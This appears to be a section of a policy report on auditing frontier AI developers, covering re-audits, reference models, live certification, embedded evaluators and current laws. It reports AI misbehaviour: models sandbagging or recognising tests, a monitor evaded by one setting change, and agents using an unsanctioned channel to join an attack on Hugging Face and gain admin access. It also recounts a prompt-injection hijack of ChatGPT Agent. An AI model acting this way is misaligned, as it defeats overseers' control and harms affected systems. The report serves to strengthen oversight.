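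The auditor needs to know which requests had different results. If the successor's 11 new failures are all requests for help with hacking, an overall margin is the wrong test, and the auditor should set a separate margin for hacking requests. The count of failures also doesn't measure how useful each answer was. A successor that complies as often as the March model but gives much better hacking advice would pass even though it is more dangerous.

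The comparison can also be misleading if the successor recognises these 2,000 requests as a test and the March model didn't, because the successor could then look safer than it will be in use. A larger test would reduce random error but would not remove this bias.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the developer makes ten more releases and compares each with the one before it, using a margin of 0.5 percentage points. Each release could comply with harmful requests 0.5 points more often than the last and still pass, so the compliance rate could rise by 5 points in total, from 1% to 6%. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

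The full 5-point increase is unlikely to happen by accident. A release that really was 0.5 points worse would pass only about one time in twenty, because the upper bound has to stay below the margin. Smaller increases are a more realistic danger. If each release were 0.2 points worse, most would pass with large enough tests, and after ten releases the rate would triple from 1% to 3%. The rate could rise faster if a developer tried many versions of each release and submitted whichever one passed.

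The auditor can prevent this by comparing every release with the same fully assessed model, in this case the March one. Any of the ten releases that is more than 0.5 points worse than that model should then fail. If each release is 0.2 points worse than the one before, the third would be 0.6 points worse than the March model and so exceed the limit. For the same purpose, IPA requires developers of certified products to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one.

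The auditor should test the reference model on more requests than the others, because any error in its result affects every later comparison. If the March model had complied with 200 of 20,000 requests instead of 20 of 2,000, the upper bound for the successor would have fallen from about 0.85 points to 0.73 without extra tests of the successor. The developer also has to keep the March model running, and the auditor has to retest it whenever the requests or the scoring change.

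A reference model becomes less useful with age. The March model can't run code, so if a successor can, comparing the two won't show how safely the successor uses that ability. Eventually the auditors will need to assess a newer model in full and make it the reference. If the 0.5-point allowance restarts each time, the drift will return, but more slowly. An absolute limit would stop it, such as a rule that no release may comply with more than 1.5% of harmful requests, whatever the reference model's rate.

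### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) already uses reference models. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Code requires these companies to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, but they needn't repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

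A separate rule in the Code lets a company compare one model with another. The older or better-studied one is the "safe reference model". Typically, this is a model that has been through the Code's full assessment with an acceptable result, and whose design, abilities and safeguards the company knows well. The company makes the comparison for one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. To count as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

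- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards, that would be likely to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies is exempt from external testing and from some publication requirements. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must have independent external evaluators assess a model unless it is "already proven comparably safe" or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code also sometimes requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview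 of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for similarly safe or safer models.

The rule makes sense for models that a company develops together. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, gives the hypothetical example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, a second full round of outside tests would probably add little, because Sonnet should be less capable.

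Successive releases are different because the newer model is usually more capable. The benchmarks in the second condition measure abilities that could cause harm, so a higher score counts against the model. In the example from the section on material changes, the March model could complete two-hour hacking tasks half the time, and its successor could complete three-hour tasks at the same rate. Unless that difference counts as negligible, the successor doesn't qualify for the exemption for cyber risk, even if it refuses harmful requests more reliably than the March model. This seems right, since the March tests of the safeguards were run on a less capable model.

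The rule is less reliable when the scores are misleading, either because the benchmark is too easy for both models or because the successor underperforms on purpose. Lightweight benchmarks take little effort to run on every release, but for the same reason they are poor at drawing out hidden abilities. The company also makes the comparison itself, and if it judges the new model similar enough, it no longer needs the outside evaluators who might have disagreed.

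An audit scheme could keep the exemption and fix much of this. It could require benchmarks hard enough that the reference model fails a good share of the tasks, and have the auditor check the comparison before the developer relies on it. It should also stop a model that qualified only by comparison from becoming the next reference model, or small errors could accumulate from one release to the next.

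### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

All these methods test the new model after the developer has trained it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to guarantee beforehand that an update can't break a chosen property. They look for a region around the model's current weights in which every possible set of weights still has that property. In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value. If θ′ is any set of weights in the region *T*, and φ measures how badly the model does on a case, the guarantee is

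average of φ(θ′) ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

where δ is the worst average the developer will accept. The developer can then train on any data with any method, as long as it moves the result back into the box if it ends up outside. An auditor could check an update of this kind by comparing each weight with its limits, without running the model at all.

The guarantee applies only to the kind of cases the researchers used to build the box, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Because they have only a sample of those cases, they need an allowance for sampling error. With 2,000 cases, 95% confidence and a score between 0 and 1, one of their formulas gives an allowance of √(ln 20 / 4,000), or about 2.7 percentage points. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%, they would have to show that no set of weights in the box fails more than about 2.3% of the sample.

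The experiments were small. One used a network with two convolutional layers and one other layer to recognise handwritten digits. Another used ResNet18, a modest image classifier, but the researchers updated only its last layer after the first task. For language, they took embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) from existing commercial models, left those models unchanged and trained a single layer on top to detect hate speech or judge sentiment. The method often guaranteed that this layer would keep much of its original accuracy.

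Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain why the method is hard to scale. Their worst-case calculation becomes more pessimistic as a network gets deeper and wider, so the permitted range for the early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen. Keeping weights within the permitted range can also prevent the model from learning. In one test on handwritten digits, a model averaged 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a small amount of data from that task to decide which weights should have more room to change.

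In an AI audit, this method is probably most promising for the filter that blocks hacking requests, because a filter can be a small classifier on top of a frozen model, like the hate-speech detector. A developer that retrained its filter every month could guarantee that the filter still caught most of the requests it used to catch. The method wouldn't work for a new base model, because the new weights won't be in a small box around the old ones. If the new model has a different architecture, the two sets of weights can't be compared at all.

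### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have reused evidence in this way for decades, usually without disaster. The best-known failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in 2017 by amending the certificate it had issued for the first 737 in 1967. Boeing therefore didn't have to certify the whole aircraft as a new design, and the reviews concentrated on what had changed. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

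The MAX had larger engines further forward on the wing, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, so that the MAX would handle more like earlier 737s. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

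The FAA commissioned an investigation by experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents hadn't evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended that regulators evaluate every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by testing a successor model's new code tool, weights and filter separately and taking everything else from the March file.

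Boeing had also relied on an old assumption that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation as they would to a familiar stabiliser fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption hadn't included the faulty sensor, which would have set off several other alarms at the same time. The crews in the two crashes faced those alarms and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. Likewise, the success rate of the misuse team in the March file may not carry over to a model that fails differently.

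Boeing had a financial reason to keep the MAX close to its predecessor. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, the company had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. An AI developer has a similar but smaller incentive if it can avoid an outside evaluation by calling its new model "similarly safe", which is a good reason to have someone else check the comparison.

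In two respects, reusing evidence is harder to justify for AI than it was for the MAX. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS and could have described it fully to the regulator, but an AI developer can't list every ability that a new model gained in training, so even an honest list of changes may leave out the important one. A derivative aircraft also keeps many of the same parts, which have decades of flights behind them, while a new set of weights may leave almost nothing in the model unchanged.

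In other respects, evidence is easier to reuse safely for AI models than for aircraft. An auditor can give two models the same 2,000 requests in an afternoon and compare every answer, which nobody can do with two aircraft and their crews. A developer that hosts its own model and has kept the old version can also restore it within hours if the comparison turns out to be wrong, though this doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the new weights from using them.

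## Certificates that expire and continuous audit of the developer

Reusing evidence shortens a re-audit, but the developer may still release another model before the auditors finish. Suppose they start on the day of release and take *a* days, and the next release comes after *r* days. The newest model then has a completed audit for only part of its time as the newest:

share of time covered = max(0, 1 − a/r)

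Anthropic's releases of 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026 were 45, 39 and 21 days apart. The table applies the formula to a 21-day audit, as in the AAL-1 example, and to a 90-day audit, which is about the shortest that could count as AAL-2.

| Release | Days until the next | 21-day audit from release | 21-day audit, begun 14 days earlier | 90-day audit from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
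| 9 June | 45 | 53% | 84% | 0% |
| 24 July | 39 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| 1 September | 21 | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Over the full 105 days, the 21-day audits that began at release would have covered the newest model 40% of the time.

Starting an audit before release helps because only the days it runs after release reduce coverage, but this helps a long audit much less. A 90-day audit would have to begin more than 69 days before release to cover any of a 21-day gap between releases, and the final weights may not exist that early. The developer could instead hold back each model until its audit is complete, but 90 days is twice the longest of these gaps, so few developers would volunteer to wait that long.

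With a release every 35 days on average, two or three 90-day audits would also be running at any time (90/35 ≈ 2.6). Repeating a whole AAL-2 audit for each of ten releases a year, at an estimated $1 million or more each, would cost at least $10 million a year. That's probably more than continuous audit at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost several million dollars a year.

A late audit is still useful, because older models stay in use. If customers use a model for a year, an audit that ends 90 days after release covers about 75% of that year. But the newest model is usually the most capable and the one outsiders know least about, so it's the worst one to leave unaudited. The formula also ignores the weeks before release, when the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

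### Live certification, step by step

A certificate can at least show when it no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. The certificate can expire on a fixed date, or it can be "live", which means that its status changes when an assumption behind it fails. They give only an outline, but Srivastava has a more detailed design for the same purpose, the Evidence Validity Register, which is as untested as the rest of R-BED. Together, the two proposals suggest a procedure like this:

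1. The auditor records what each finding depends on, such as the model version, the filters, the tools and the way customers reach the model. Each finding also gets a review date and an expiry date.
2. The developer tells the auditor about a change before making it, and monitoring software reports any other changes it detects.
3. If a change breaks one of the conditions, the certificate automatically gets a flag or a lower grade.
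4. The auditor works out which findings the change could affect and repeats the tests behind them.
5. If the findings still hold, the auditor restores the certificate for the new version. If they don't, the auditor amends or withdraws it.

Suppose the developer in the running example gives notice in May that it will connect the March model to a tool that runs code. The certificate says the cyberattack finding holds only if the model has no such tool, so that finding is flagged on the day the tool goes live. The finding that managers followed the release procedure in March is unaffected. The auditor then repeats the intrusion tasks with the tool connected.

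Not every change needs the same response. In Srivastava's design, each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and how heavily it depends on each. The response depends on that and on the size of the change:

| How the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
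| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support existing uses until a deadline but can't support new ones, so an electricity grid operator could keep using the model until then but couldn't give it more control. "Invalid" evidence stops counting at once, and the claim it supported becomes unresolved. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, so nobody gains by leaving the list empty.

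Under this table, fifty small patches to a component that is merely relevant would have no effect on the evidence, however large their combined effect on the component. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and leaves each organisation to set a cumulative limit. An organisation could enforce that limit by comparing every version with a fixed reference model.

"Downgrade" can also be misleading. If the developer replaces the model, the auditor has evidence about the old model, not weaker evidence about the new one. Changing the certificate from AAL-2 to AAL-1 would suggest that someone had done an AAL-1 audit of the new model, so Reynolds's label "unresolved" fits better. A lower grade makes sense when the same evidence now deserves less confidence, for example because someone has found a flaw in the auditor's methods.

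Each finding should have its own status. If a certificate depends on ten independent conditions, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given month, at least one will fail in about 40% of months (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Buyers would soon ignore a certificate that was so often under review, especially if most of the failures affected findings they didn't rely on.

Live certification shows the gap in coverage but doesn't close it. If a material change comes every 21 days and each review takes five days, the certificate is fully up to date 76% of the time. If each review takes 21 days, it is never fully up to date. The system also gives developers a reason not to report changes, since a developer loses part of its certificate as soon as it reports one but keeps the whole certificate if it doesn't report the change and the auditor doesn't find out.

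### Three cadences

As mentioned earlier, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check each thing only as often as it is likely to change, which gives three cadences:

| Cadence | What belongs to it | Question in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, every six or twelve months | Governance, safety culture, security, incident response and the design of the release procedure | Does anyone have the power to stop a release? |
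| Event-triggered | Training runs, post-training, releases and incidents | Did managers follow the procedure in May, and what can the successor do? |
| Continuous and automated | The behaviour of the API, configuration and patterns of use | Is the filter on, and is the right model answering? |

A single claim may need continuous checks, tests after each change, and periodic reviews. To support the claim that a filter stops misuse, auditors would continuously check that the filter is on, test it each time the developer retrains it, and review the team that responds to its alerts once a year. Srivastava says that evidence stays valid for a period, so auditors don't have to rerun every test all the time.

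The continuous checks are most useful for catching brief lapses. If the developer switched the filter off for ten days, a one-day inspection on a random date each year would have about a 3% chance of falling in that period. A weekly automated check would catch the lapse, provided the check worked.

Auditors can't safely assume that a developer's monitoring works as intended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring by one METR evaluator. The evaluator found that changing a single software setting made the activity of AI agents look as if it came from another source, so the monitor ignored it. A separate bug also caused the monitor to miss calls made by subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Nobody watching the monitor's output would have seen anything wrong. Auditors therefore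 need to attack the monitors from time to time as well as read their reports.

Someone other than the developer should be able to start an event-triggered review. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that alone decides when reviews happen may ask for them when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would make that harder.

### Is the deployed model the audited one?

One continuous check is whether customers are getting the model that the auditors examined. Auditors can test this by sending the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the audited model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method. For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the service and several from the trusted copy, scores them, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so answers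 that keep ranking near the top or bottom indicate that the service differs from the audited model.

Many such tests assume that the service always runs the model the same way. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, tried six of them on coding agents, whose providers may legitimately change the system prompt or switch step-by-step reasoning on and off. With one open model, three of the six tests wrongly flagged every honest service that had switched reasoning off. More testing makes this problem worse, because a larger sample shows the permitted difference more clearly. When Lu and colleagues compared some of their own measures with the default configuration alone, quadrupling the testing raised the average false-positive rate from 24% to 37%.

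They solve this by first running the genuine model in every permitted configuration, and flagging the service only if none of those configurations explains all the evidence. They tested this in 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest services, the method detected 97% of substitutes on average. An older method, from *KBF* (2026), detected 64%, and the rank-based test detected 3% in the settings where it could be used. The new method was weakest on blends of the claimed model with a close relative. The developers tested their own method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

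With daily checks, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce three or four false alarms a year for a developer that never swapped the model. If the developer did swap the model on one day in a hundred, about half of all alarms would be false. An alarm should therefore start a review of the developer's logs rather than downgrade the certificate by itself.

To use the method on developers, auditors would also need reference answers they had recorded from the model they audited. For closed models, Lu and colleagues took their reference answers from a commercial gateway to the model. That can expose a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model, but if the developer itself had changed the model, the reference answers would have changed too.

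The other possible adjustment is to permit only the configurations that auditors have tested. The method is designed to ignore permitted changes, but in one experiment, three permitted configurations had a larger effect on the agent's behaviour than three altered versions of the model, one of which had lost its tendency to refuse requests. A match therefore shows that the model is the same, but not that it behaves as it did in the audit.

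*Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) also recommends the simpler check of saving the configuration that a developer declares at launch and comparing it with later declarations. In one case, the declared context window (how much text the model can handle at once) grew from 1,048,576 tokens in the preview to 1,310,720 in production.

A dishonest provider could evade the statistical tests by recognising unusual test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Lu and colleagues make this harder by using tasks that look like ordinary coding work. A provider could also substitute another model for only some of the traffic. If it did so in 1% of sessions, an auditor who sampled 100 sessions would have a 63% chance of including at least one substituted session, and one might not be enough to raise an alarm. Auditors can also cheat, by choosing the comparison that gives the result they want.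 To prevent this, *Ventor-QTest* (2026) uses a form of pre-registration and requires auditors to keep every answer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains a different approach, hardware attestation. A processor runs the software in a protected area, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and data it has loaded, and signs a report with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. If those data include the weights, an auditor can compare the fingerprint with that of the audited model. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so there is no statistical error rate, but every approved version needs its own fingerprint.

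Attestation requires the developer's cooperation and suitable hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running the audit itself inside such hardware, accepts that everyone still has to trust the hardware provider. An attestation report also covers only the machines that produce it, so a developer could serve some customers from other machines. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that the hardware's protected area will run whatever code it is given. Attestation can therefore prove that the audited model is answering, but not that the audit found all of the model's dangerous capabilities.

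### Certifying the developer's release process

As with the March file, findings about the design of the developer's release procedure can remain valid from one model to the next. A certificate for the process is therefore still in force on the day of a new release, while a certificate for the previous model provides little evidence about the new one.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that findings should apply to a defined service or decision process, with a stated version and use, rather than to a developer or model family in the abstract. A process certificate can meet that condition if it makes claims only about the process, but customers may misread it as a claim about the developer's new model.

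A developer can follow a sound process and still release an unsafe model. Suppose 10% of candidate models are unsafe, and the process catches 95% of those. Over ten candidates, the chance that at least one unsafe model gets through is about 5%. If newer models are harder to test and the process catches only half of the unsafe ones, the chance rises to 40%. The staff would follow the same steps in both cases, so an auditor who checked only the steps would issue the same certificate.

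There is some evidence that this can happen. Charnock and colleagues cite a model called Hacker-Opus, which showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated cyberattack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had not detected severe misalignment in it. Anthropic also reviews its training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking, but it has acknowledged that these reviews missed some problematic tasks, and it hasn't measured how well the reviews work.

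Showing that a developer reliably follows its process also takes a long time. If auditors see managers follow the release procedure ten times in a row, they can only be 95% confident that managers skip it less than about 26% of the time. Getting that figure below 10% takes 29 releases in a row, or nearly three years at one release every 35 days, and the procedure would probably have changed by then.

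Auditors could learn more by testing the process directly. With the agreement of a few executives, they could submit a model with a planted cyber capability as if it were an ordinary candidate, and see whether anyone stopped the release. Repeated trials would estimate the detection probability of the developer's process, as the trials described earlier would for an auditor. The developer would need a safeguard to keep the planted model from reaching customers.

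The best arrangement is probably to certify the process once a year, run a short test of each new model, and report the two results separately. On release day, a public register could show that the developer had followed its procedure but that the model's cyber capability was still unresolved. If the short test took five days, its results would cover the newest model for 89%, 87% and 76% of the three gaps in the table at the start of this section.

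### Evaluators inside the company

Reviews this fast are hard to run from outside because each one may need a new contract and new access. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They want evaluators there continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who already know the systems can begin testing while a model is still in training, which reduces the audit work left after release. At one release every 35 days, though, a quarterly report would cover two or three models, so the public would still need a live register between reports.

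Embedded evaluators can also see problems during training that are no longer visible in the finished model. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may later stop showing such signs in its reasoning even though the behaviour remains.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. Apollo argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing seems right.

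Other industries already have resident inspectors. Each US nuclear plant has at least two, and a federal regulator keeps examiners on site at banks with assets over $500 billion. These inspectors represent the government, and the plant or bank can't simply send them away, whereas embedded AI evaluators mostly depend on the developer's invitation. Anthropic has started to give METR embedded access, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI promised.

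The main objection is capture, meaning that evaluators gradually come to see things as the company does. In Krywko's article, Maurice Chiodo predicts that evaluators with a badge and a desk will make friends with the staff at Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

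Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Relying on staff makes capture hard to avoid, since evaluators who keep their distance will probably hear less from them. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for being lenient about ties with family, friends and colleagues, and daily contact with staff would create more of those ties.

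Charnock and colleagues suggest that people from the evaluators' organisation who don't work inside the developer should periodically review the embedded team's findings. These reviewers could notice when a conclusion was milder than the evidence warranted, but they would be less likely to notice a question the team never asked. Rotating the team would help with that, but each newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems.

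Another risk is that evaluators hope for a job at the company. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and developers. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Few people have the skills to audit frontier models, so if a long ban would exclude too many of them, Brundage and colleagues would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

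People also disagree about what evaluators may publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could redact proprietary or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that this distinction will hold, because she expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* supports her concern, reporting that what developers regard as crucial trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer only a narrow right to redact, and would have the evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. This seems the minimum, since readers can't otherwise tell whether the redacted text was a minor security detail or the main reason for concern.

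Measures that protect trade secrets can weaken evaluators' independence. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If such a rule applied to whole organisations, each could embed evaluators at only one developer at a time and would find it much harder to risk losing that client.

Using two teams from different organisations would reduce dependence on either one and give a rough estimate of how many problems both had missed. Suppose one team finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every problem was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about four remain. But if both teams had become too friendly with the same managers, they would tend to overlook the same problems,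 and the estimate would be too low.

None of these safeguards stops a developer from ending the arrangement after a critical report. A contract could discourage this by setting a minimum term of several years and requiring the developer to publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early. The evaluators would also need the right to publish whatever they had found by then.

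## What current laws and outside assessments provide

Embedded evaluators would be in a stronger position if the law required developers to give them access. As of early December 2026, only Illinois's law, of those discussed here, requires regular independent audits of frontier developers, and the first audits aren't due until 2028. Outside assessors have still done some work inside AI companies by invitation, and enough is public about several of these engagements to compare them, at least roughly, with the AAL table.

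### State laws in the US

Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires an independent audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Act also sets requirements for access, record-keeping and publication of the results. The Coalition offered input on the bill's wording, so it isn't a neutral source on how well the Act will work.

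In the summer of 2026, Anthropic released a model every 35 days on average. At that rate, about ten models would appear between annual audits. For each new or modified frontier model, the Act relies on a transparency report that the developer publishes before deployment. On release day, buyers would therefore have the developer's own account of the model, but they might wait up to a year for the auditor's opinion.

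California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require audits, although an earlier draft would have required them from 2030. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could presumably comply by disclosing almost no involvement.

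The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a model is "substantially modified". SB 53 therefore largely lets each company define a material change, so two developers could make the same change and only one of them report it. The law is stronger on models that only staff use, because large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use.

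*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains the reasoning behind this design. Because companies hold much of the expertise, California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, but gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. One author works at Transluce and another has since joined Anthropic, which suggests how small that ecosystem is.

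Of the two California laws on auditors mentioned earlier, SB 813 leaves the standards to working groups convened by a state agency, and AB 1405 bans anyone who isn't on the new register from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, a legislative commission is studying how the state could license auditors, and a bill is possible in early 2027.

The scope of the ban in AB 1405 depends on the definition of "audit". CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for several related activities, in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. If California reads "audit" narrowly, an organisation could avoid registering by calling its work an assessment, as OpenAI and its outside evaluators already do. A broad reading could force a university group to register before it published a test of a chatbot.

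New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an audit. There is no federal equivalent, and the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so a developer not covered by these state laws has no audit duty in the United States.

### Europe and the White House Accord

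The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must evaluate any model the Act classes as posing systemic risk, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, but they can do this in-house. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has more power than an invited assessor because the developer can't decline.

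The voluntary Code of Practice goes further. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions that include the "similarly safe" rule. For their most capable models, they also agree to send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless they will release a more capable model within a month. This exemption avoids some duplication because the new model will need its own report, but customers who stay with the older model must rely on an older report.

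Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force. In November, OpenAI said its new programme of outside assessments supported its commitments under the accord. That may well be true, but if the accord doesn't set a level of assurance, a six-week pilot could count as much as several years of continuous audit.

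| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit | Level of assurance or access | At a new release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; first audits due in 2028 | Yes, every year | Some access requirements, apparently no graded level | The developer publishes its own report before deployment |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | None | The developer publishes its own report, including for substantial modifications |
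| California SB 813 | Law; working groups will set standards | No | Left to the standards | Left to the standards |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No, but auditors must register | None | No rule |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | None | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | In force | No, but the Commission can appoint experts | None | The developer evaluates each model that poses systemic risk |
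| EU Code of Practice | In use; signing is voluntary | Yes, with exceptions | "Appropriate" access, not defined in detail | A full risk assessment, with some reuse of earlier work |
| White House Accord | Signed; voluntary | Promised | None reported | None reported |

The gap in the fourth column is more serious for assurance levels. Suppose two Illinois developers each commission a yearly audit, and one auditor spends three weeks reading documents while the other spends six months inside the company. Unless the state or the auditors adopt assurance grades, both developers can say they have passed an independent audit. SB 813's working groups may be best placed to fix this, because they have to write standards for auditors anyway.

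### The US government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes one such test from July 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later tested the released version by attacking it.

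CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections would stop them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through the content it reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. This is an example of the problem described earlier, where parts that look safe separately are unsafe together. A tester with a list of known flaws and no time to combine them would probably have passed the product.

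CAISI has since halted publication of its work. It can still help developers fix their products without publishing, but a hospital or a bank can't assess a test without seeing its methods and results. Unpublished government testing would raise the government's confidence more than anyone else's. The agreements are also voluntary, so a developer that disliked the results could stop taking part.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

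The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was one of the first to examine a serious failure inside a frontier AI company. According to *sept 2026 update* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unsanctioned channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems.

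Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If the three had spent eight hours a day reading those messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each.

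They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said he lacked good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing and why, so nobody knows how likely the investigation was to find something that the agents had missed.

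An investigation also differs from the audits described so far because its purpose is to establish what happened, not to test a developer's claim against a criterion. Its findings about past events therefore stay valid when a new model comes out. For example, the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack will still be true after OpenAI replaces every model involved. A conclusion about how OpenAI's agents behave now would go out of date like any other finding about a model.

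The investigation covers only one event. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, called that event one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may contest that number, but if it is roughly right, a careful account of one incident is little evidence of how the company handles the rest.

In a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, attacked the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

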